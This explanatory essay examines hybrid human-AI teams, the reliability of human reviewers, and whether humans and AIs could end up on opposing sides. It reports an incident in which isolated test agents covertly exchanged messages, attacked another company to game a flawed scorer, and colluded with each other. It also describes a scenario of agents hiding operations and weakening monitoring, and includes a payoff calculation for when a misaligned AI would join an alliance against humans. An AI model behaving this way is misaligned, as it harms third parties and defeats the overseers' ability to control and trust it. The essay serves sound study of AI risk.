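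Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will be the main reason for keeping people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, became the leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. When companies can leave others to pay for their accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to make the companies pay.

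Hospitals offer some support for their view. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. Yet Prospect reports that the clinic has 55% more radiologists than it did nine years earlier, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. But those radiologists probably still improve the clinic's work, so the example doesn't show what would happen if they no longer did.

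*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes competition as a force that pushes people out, leading managers to cede authority to AI even though nobody planned to. Once AI sets the pace, companies need still more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take back control.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a different objection. The group expects AI to begin a cycle of improving itself within two to ten years, which could let it overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on.

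The disagreement about competition is partly about how often careless companies suffer for their mistakes. Self-driving cars are a favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor, because everyone can see a crash and a regulator can take away a licence. A bank whose AI makes bad loans might prosper for years before anyone notices the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to armies, because they leave military AI out of their analysis.

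### Do required reviewers check anything?

If the law requires a reviewer but competition rewards speed, a company may be tempted to keep a nominal reviewer who approves everything. The evidence that this happens is mixed, though people often warn about it. Sparrow and Henschke, for example, claim that people trust reliable machines too much, but they cite a study from 1999, long before current AI. Two medical studies from 2026 are more relevant.

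The kidney specialists in the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues did not show strong automation bias. They gave up a correct answer for an incorrect suggestion only once, and they were far more likely to reject good advice. But they had to think about each case before they saw the suggestion, unlike a reviewer who only has to click "approve".

In Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, radiologists doing their ordinary work rejected fewer of the AI's findings over time. This could reflect carelessness or justified trust.

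An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is checking the decisions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets ten wrong. A careful reviewer rejects those ten, while a careless one rejects ten at random without reading anything, so both approve 99%. To tell them apart, the employer could secretly add 100 decisions it knows are wrong, though Article 14 doesn't require this. The careful reviewer should catch nearly all of them, while the careless reviewer would catch about one.

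Even a careful reviewer needs the right information. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators had no direct indicator of an important cooling-water level. They wrongly concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. They were using their own judgment, but their override made the accident worse. Elish argues that the design of the control room contributed to their mistake, although much of the news coverage blamed the operators.

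### Taking direction from the machine

People may also stay in a team and keep contributing while the AI makes the decisions. American defence planners originally intended the opposite. In November 2015 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, promoted "human-machine teaming", in which computers would help people make better decisions faster. According to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015), his example was the victory of two amateurs with three PCs in the 2005 freestyle chess tournament. He also thought America's main advantage was its people. Human-machine teaming of this kind became known as centaur warfighting, a term Sparrow and Henschke credit to Paul Scharre.

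The chess example was out of date when Work used it, because the centaurs' lead over engines was already small by 2014. Work also made exceptions for cyberattacks and very fast missiles, which leave no time for a person to intervene. If combat gets faster, more decisions will fall under those exceptions.

Sparrow and Henschke expect many military teams to be minotaurs instead, named after the mythical creature with a bull's head and a man's body. In a minotaur team, the AI makes the decisions and people carry them out. They expect this because AI has advanced quickly at mental tasks such as identifying targets and planning routes, while robots still struggle with mud, snow, buildings and unfamiliar objects. For many jobs in land warfare, it is therefore easier to replace the commander than the soldier who loads the gun.

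Their clearest civilian example is an Amazon warehouse. Software chooses where to store products so that they are quickest to collect, and workers could not find them without instructions from a handheld device. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes that software assigns, while sensors monitor their speed and driving. These workers have kept their jobs but lost much of their authority. They still add something the machine lacks, so synergy can be positive. The budget test could also justify keeping them, as long as robots cost more or do the work worse.

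Software that helps manage workers is already common. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports an OECD survey in which 90% of the American managers polled had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. A single tool may only monitor performance, so the survey doesn't show how many people take orders from a machine. California's new law restricts using these tools in dismissals but still allows them to assign work.

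In combat, advice from an AI could gradually turn into orders. An AI that combines information from drones, satellites and soldiers' cameras may detect a threat that no single soldier could. Once its advice is usually right, a soldier who ignores it endangers the rest of the unit. Sparrow and Henschke think this creates a strong moral case for obeying the AI, because obeying would save lives. They are also troubled by a machine sending soldiers to their deaths, because this seems to treat soldiers as mere tools. But they concede that human commanders sometimes treat soldiers in much the same way.

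It can be hard to say who is in charge of a minotaur team. The warehouse worker takes instructions from software, but Amazon's managers chose the software and its goals. Similarly, Sparrow and Henschke hope that human officers would command any AI squad leader. The same organisation can therefore look like a minotaur to the people at the bottom and a centaur to those at the top.

Minotaur teams also depend on robots remaining worse than people at physical work. For societies that don't want machines to command people, Sparrow and Henschke propose investing heavily in robots that could do the soldiers' work. But they warn that the software those robots would need to cope with the physical world could also make AI a better commander.

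## What would a temporary hybrid stage do to the line between humans and AIs?

People who worry about powerful AI often picture two sides, humans and AIs, competing for control of the world. Whether this picture is accurate may depend on how long hybrid teams last. The argument has five steps:

1. While hybrid teams do better than unaided people and unaided AI, the strongest actors in business, research and war are hybrid teams.
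2. These teams compete mainly with one another, so there are people and AI systems on every side of a major conflict. "Humans against AIs" then describes no actual pair of sides.
3. If AI later does better alone, teams that want to keep up shed their people.
4. The strongest actors then consist only of AI systems.
5. Most people are now outside the groups that hold most of the power. The line between humans and AIs returns, and the two sides could come into conflict.

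Evidence from chess and the AI companies supports step 1. Freestyle teams did better than engines alone for some years, and Anthropic's research in 2026 advanced mostly through people working with AI. The experiments in medicine and forecasting support the first half of step 3, because teams often did worse than AI alone once the AI was well ahead of people. The second half has less support, because companies have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff, and laws or customers may keep people in place. Step 4 is a prediction, since no major organisation yet runs without people.

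The chess example can't support step 5, because an engine has no aims beyond the game. When centaurs stopped outplaying engines alone, the human players lost a hobby, but no group of engines opposed them. The line between humans and AIs would matter only if AI systems had aims that conflicted with people's and found it easier to side with one another than with people.

### Why a blurred line could protect people

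In a 1994 essay quoted in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if short people killed all the tall people overnight. He argued that many groups could seize power if their members coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people know that another group might be the next victim, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations.

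Katja Grace, who writes about the risks of AI, uses a similar idea in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* to explain how law might protect people from much stronger AIs. In her account, law works because the members of a large group commit in advance to defending anyone a smaller group attacks. A plotter who wants to rob a minority has to win over most of the group, measured by power, before someone reports the plot. Those who join also weaken a rule that protects them, since they could be in the next minority. Neither obstacle depends on kindness, so both could also restrain AIs.

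A clear line between humans and AIs would weaken both obstacles. An AI could expect other AIs to take its side without approaching them first, which would make plotting safer. Robbing humans could also look like a special case that need not lead to attacks on anyone else. Grace therefore thinks people would be safer in a world with many kinds of robots and "robot-human amalgams", where it is harder to tell who is on which side. She warns against giving the two groups separate laws.

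Hybrid teams put humans and AIs in the same organisation, but that may not be enough to blur the line between them. In a company with 50 people and 10,000 agents, most agents may have little to do with any person. The law already draws a clear line too, because people can own property and make contracts while AI systems can't. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that this legal regime would probably trap humans and advanced AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other did, although both would prefer peace. If they are right, working together blurs the line only partly.

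### What a misaligned AI stands to lose

A misaligned AI has aims that differ from those of the people it works for. During the hybrid period, it still needs people to give it access to computers and data, sign contracts, and do physical work. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a person's power depends heavily on whether others employ, pay and listen to them. The same would be true of an AI that was only somewhat cleverer than people. If its owners kept the proceeds of its work and it had no legal rights, it would gain power slowly.

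Joining other AIs against humanity would cost such an AI everything its human partners provide. Let a be the share of its current results that it could achieve without people, s what it would gain by taking people's resources (measured on the same scale), and p the chance that the alliance succeeds. If failure would leave it with nothing, joining pays only if

p × (a + s) > 1

The table shows an invented case in which taking people's resources would add 50% to the AI's current results (s = 0.5).

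| Results the AI could achieve without people | Chance of success it would need |
|---|---|
| 30% | Not worth it even if success is certain |
| 60% | 91% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 67% |

In the first row, the AI would have only 80% of what it has now if it won. By the last row, people no longer contribute anything, so the AI wouldn't lose their contributions by attacking, but it would still need a two-in-three chance of winning to justify an attack. Shedding human members therefore makes an attack more attractive, but not necessarily worthwhile.

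A plot may also become more likely to succeed, because people who no longer take part in the work will find it harder to notice. An AI that expects its company to replace it soon has less to lose by joining. If each AI expected half as much from staying, every threshold would halve, and even the AI in the first row would join a plot with about a 63% chance of success.

When a company sheds its human workers, its AI still depends on people elsewhere for power stations, chip factories and repairs. Turning against humanity would therefore deprive AIs of things they need until they can do without people across the whole economy, which could happen long after the first teams shed their human members.

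*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model to examine how a war between humans and AIs might start. In such models, two sides that would both gain from a peaceful deal may still fight because they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other to keep the deal. The paper argues that both problems are especially likely in this case, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Shedding human team members would make the trust problem worse. An AI that needs people has a reason to keep its promises to them, but people who expect to become unnecessary can't count on that reason lasting. They might try to restrict the AI while they still can, and the AI might expect this and act first.

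### A group of AIs inside a company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. No person ordered the attack, and agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

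Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. One agent coordinated much of the group's work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often helped one another even when this did nothing for their own task. She had not expected this.

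The incident shows that AIs can form a large group with its own purpose inside an organisation that still depends on people. This complicates the five steps, in which the AIs end up on their own side only after teams have shed their people. OpenAI as a whole was a hybrid organisation, but a line between people and AIs appeared first in a part of it where people were not involved in the agents' work from moment to moment.

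The incident is much weaker evidence that AIs would form lasting alliances. The attack wound down within days, after many of the agents' runs had ended. The agents were also very similar. Greenblatt (2026) reports that most of the activity came from a single internal model and only about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would side with each other against their owners.

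The agents also did not set out to oppose humanity. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A shared interest in a test score gives a group little reason to stay together once the test is over. The LessWrong version of the report describes one agent that refused to take part after judging the activity malicious.

OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after July 13. The investigation covered neither. Groups of this kind may therefore have formed repeatedly, though this doesn't mean any one group lasted.

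Cotra thinks future groups could last. She expected leading agents to be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within about six months. The group could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control as people handed over more of the work. A commenter under her essay explains the July incident more simply, suggesting that a system that tries very hard to complete its task finds communication and concealment useful. That explains the cheating well, but it explains less clearly why agents would give up their own chance of success to help others.

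In Cotra's scenario, people would still be working at the company when they lost control of it. The AIs would need people to keep supplying computing power, but those people wouldn't have to know what they were supporting. An AI's dependence on people protects them only if they can tell when to stop helping.

### Four other outcomes

Hybrid teams might last. Conflicts would then run between companies or countries, each with its own people and AI systems, and the argument would stop at step 2. Grace gives a reason to expect them to last. She says we should compare AI agents with people who have the latest AI tools, not with unaided people. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who used AI.

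A tool can do much of the same thinking as an agent, but a person has to decide what to ask of it. Grace accepts that passing work back and forth slows people down, especially in brief tasks, but the delay matters less when the task is important. Someone making a large financial decision, for example, loses almost nothing by fetching a calculator. Employers also can't be sure what an agent's values are, so they may prefer a person with tools even if the agent is slightly more capable.

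She argues that if people with tools did only slightly worse than agents, they would face less pressure to hand over control, and governments could offset the gap, for example by subsidising human involvement. She doesn't claim that people with tools will do better than agents.

Companies have since built agents on a large scale and used them for research, so Grace's suggestion that tools might do most of the large, important work looks less likely than it did in 2022. Her argument about trust has held up better, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after agents exceeded their permitted scope. A commenter on her essay makes a more basic objection, that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs should beat a person with an AI. This doesn't always follow, because the person may have different strengths, but Google DeepMind's team of ten chess programs showed that machines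 can supply some of that variety too.

Fields might instead shed people at different times. Suppose AI runs trading firms alone, while hospitals, courts and armies remain hybrid. The trading AIs have no human colleagues, but they depend on people to enforce their contracts and supply their electricity, so no single line divides humans from AIs. How stable this would be depends on which fields shed people first. A court or regulator can cut off AIs that control trading firms, but AIs that control military strategy or the development of new AI could use that power in every other field.

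People might also stop doing the work but still own the companies. The main line would then be between owners and everyone else. In a dispute over taxes, for instance, a company's AI systems would be on the side of its shareholders against its former employees. Kulveit and Hadshar warn that the extra power of hybrid teams could worsen inequalities of power between people, so this line could start to form before people leave the work.

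But ownership only works while someone enforces it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and predicts that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power. The comparison assumes that human owners would understand the AIs' work as little as mice understand a city, and that the AIs would not share the owners' aims.

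If the AIs did share those aims, teams could shed all their human members without AIs becoming a side opposed to humans. A hospital run by AI could keep treating patients as its former doctors would have wanted. Conflicts between such AIs would come from disagreements among the people they served.

Grace's comparison with corporations suggests that the AIs' aims might not have to match people's perfectly. Corporations are far more capable than any individual, and their goals differ from humanity's, but people have mostly kept the resulting problems under control. Grace acknowledges the possible reply that corporations consist of people who can rein them in. Shedding would remove this restraint, because human employees of a misaligned AI company can object, leak documents or refuse to work. Without them, only outsiders could stop the company.

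### Would shared institutions hold?

Matthew Barnett thinks the line between humans and AIs may do little harm even if their aims differ. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (April 2024), he predicted that misaligned AIs would campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their work for property, which would benefit both sides. He also predicted that no single AI would become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He compares misaligned AIs to genetically engineered people, who might become cleverer than everyone else but would still mostly work within existing institutions. His *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes giving AIs some legal freedoms so that they can pursue their aims openly and have less reason to deceive.

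In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that AIs with property would have a stake in the legal system. If a group of them took human property by force, other AIs would fear losing their own, and would work and invest less.

An economic model by Thompson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a superintelligent AI that wants to acquire as much as it can. In the model, such an AI doesn't take everything if people can escape to a rival AI. If they can't escape, it still gains by leaving them productive, as a dictator does better by taxing a country than by ruining it. An AI with no long-term interest in people may also hold back, because they can refuse to produce more for it. But all three protections depend on people producing something the AI values, so they would weaken if people became unnecessary throughout the economy.

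*If Anyone Builds It* replies that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds to check that they are trustworthy, and people could not take part in agreements that depend on such checks.

The comparison with hens works less well the more closely people and AIs are connected. In an economy full of mixed partnerships, an AI that seized a person's property would also hurt the AIs that worked with her or had lent her money, so they would have reason to defend her. Once teams had shed all their human members, few AIs would lose anything from such a seizure, and taking from people might look as harmless to them as collecting eggs.

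Barnett's proposal is therefore most likely to work if AIs acquire rights and obligations while they still need people. But early rights are also risky, because an AI that can own property and sign contracts needs people less, even though it has more to lose by breaking the law. In the earlier calculation, legal rights would raise both the value of staying and what the AI could achieve alone, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

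### Why timing matters as much as length

In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar argue that even a brief hybrid period could decide what happens afterwards. People working with AI have more power to influence the future than people alone ever had, and they can see more clearly what very advanced AI will be like. Kulveit and Hadshar add that people could use this extra power badly. They expect the most important AI safety work and the main decisions about where to use AI to happen during this period. Once AIs are clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course.

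The order in which fields change matters too. In their view, it would help if AI improved work on safety before it took over AI research in general, or if it helped people coordinate before it gave anyone much more power. If coordination and manufacturing advanced first, for example, people might use fairly limited AI systems to negotiate restrictions on more powerful ones.

A long hybrid period can therefore be less useful than a short one. Suppose AI research sheds its human researchers in 2032. Hybrid teams that work on safety from 2029 to 2031 have two years to influence the systems that take over. If those teams instead work from 2031 to 2037, they last three times as long, but only their first year comes before the takeover.

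Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that anyone can predict the order. They recommend that people get good at correcting course and practise working in hybrid teams now, in the fields where automation has gone furthest.

Their claim is weaker if conflicts never pit humans against AIs. People could still change course after the hybrid period if AIs kept serving their aims or remained bound by shared laws. But a society that relies on this has to establish those aims and laws beforehand, and laws take time. The EU's rules on human oversight, for example, take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. If the hybrid period in software is as brief as Amodei fears, it could be over in some companies before then. Companies can act faster, as the pauses of 2026 showed, but only if someone there still has the authority to stop the work and understands it well enough to know when.
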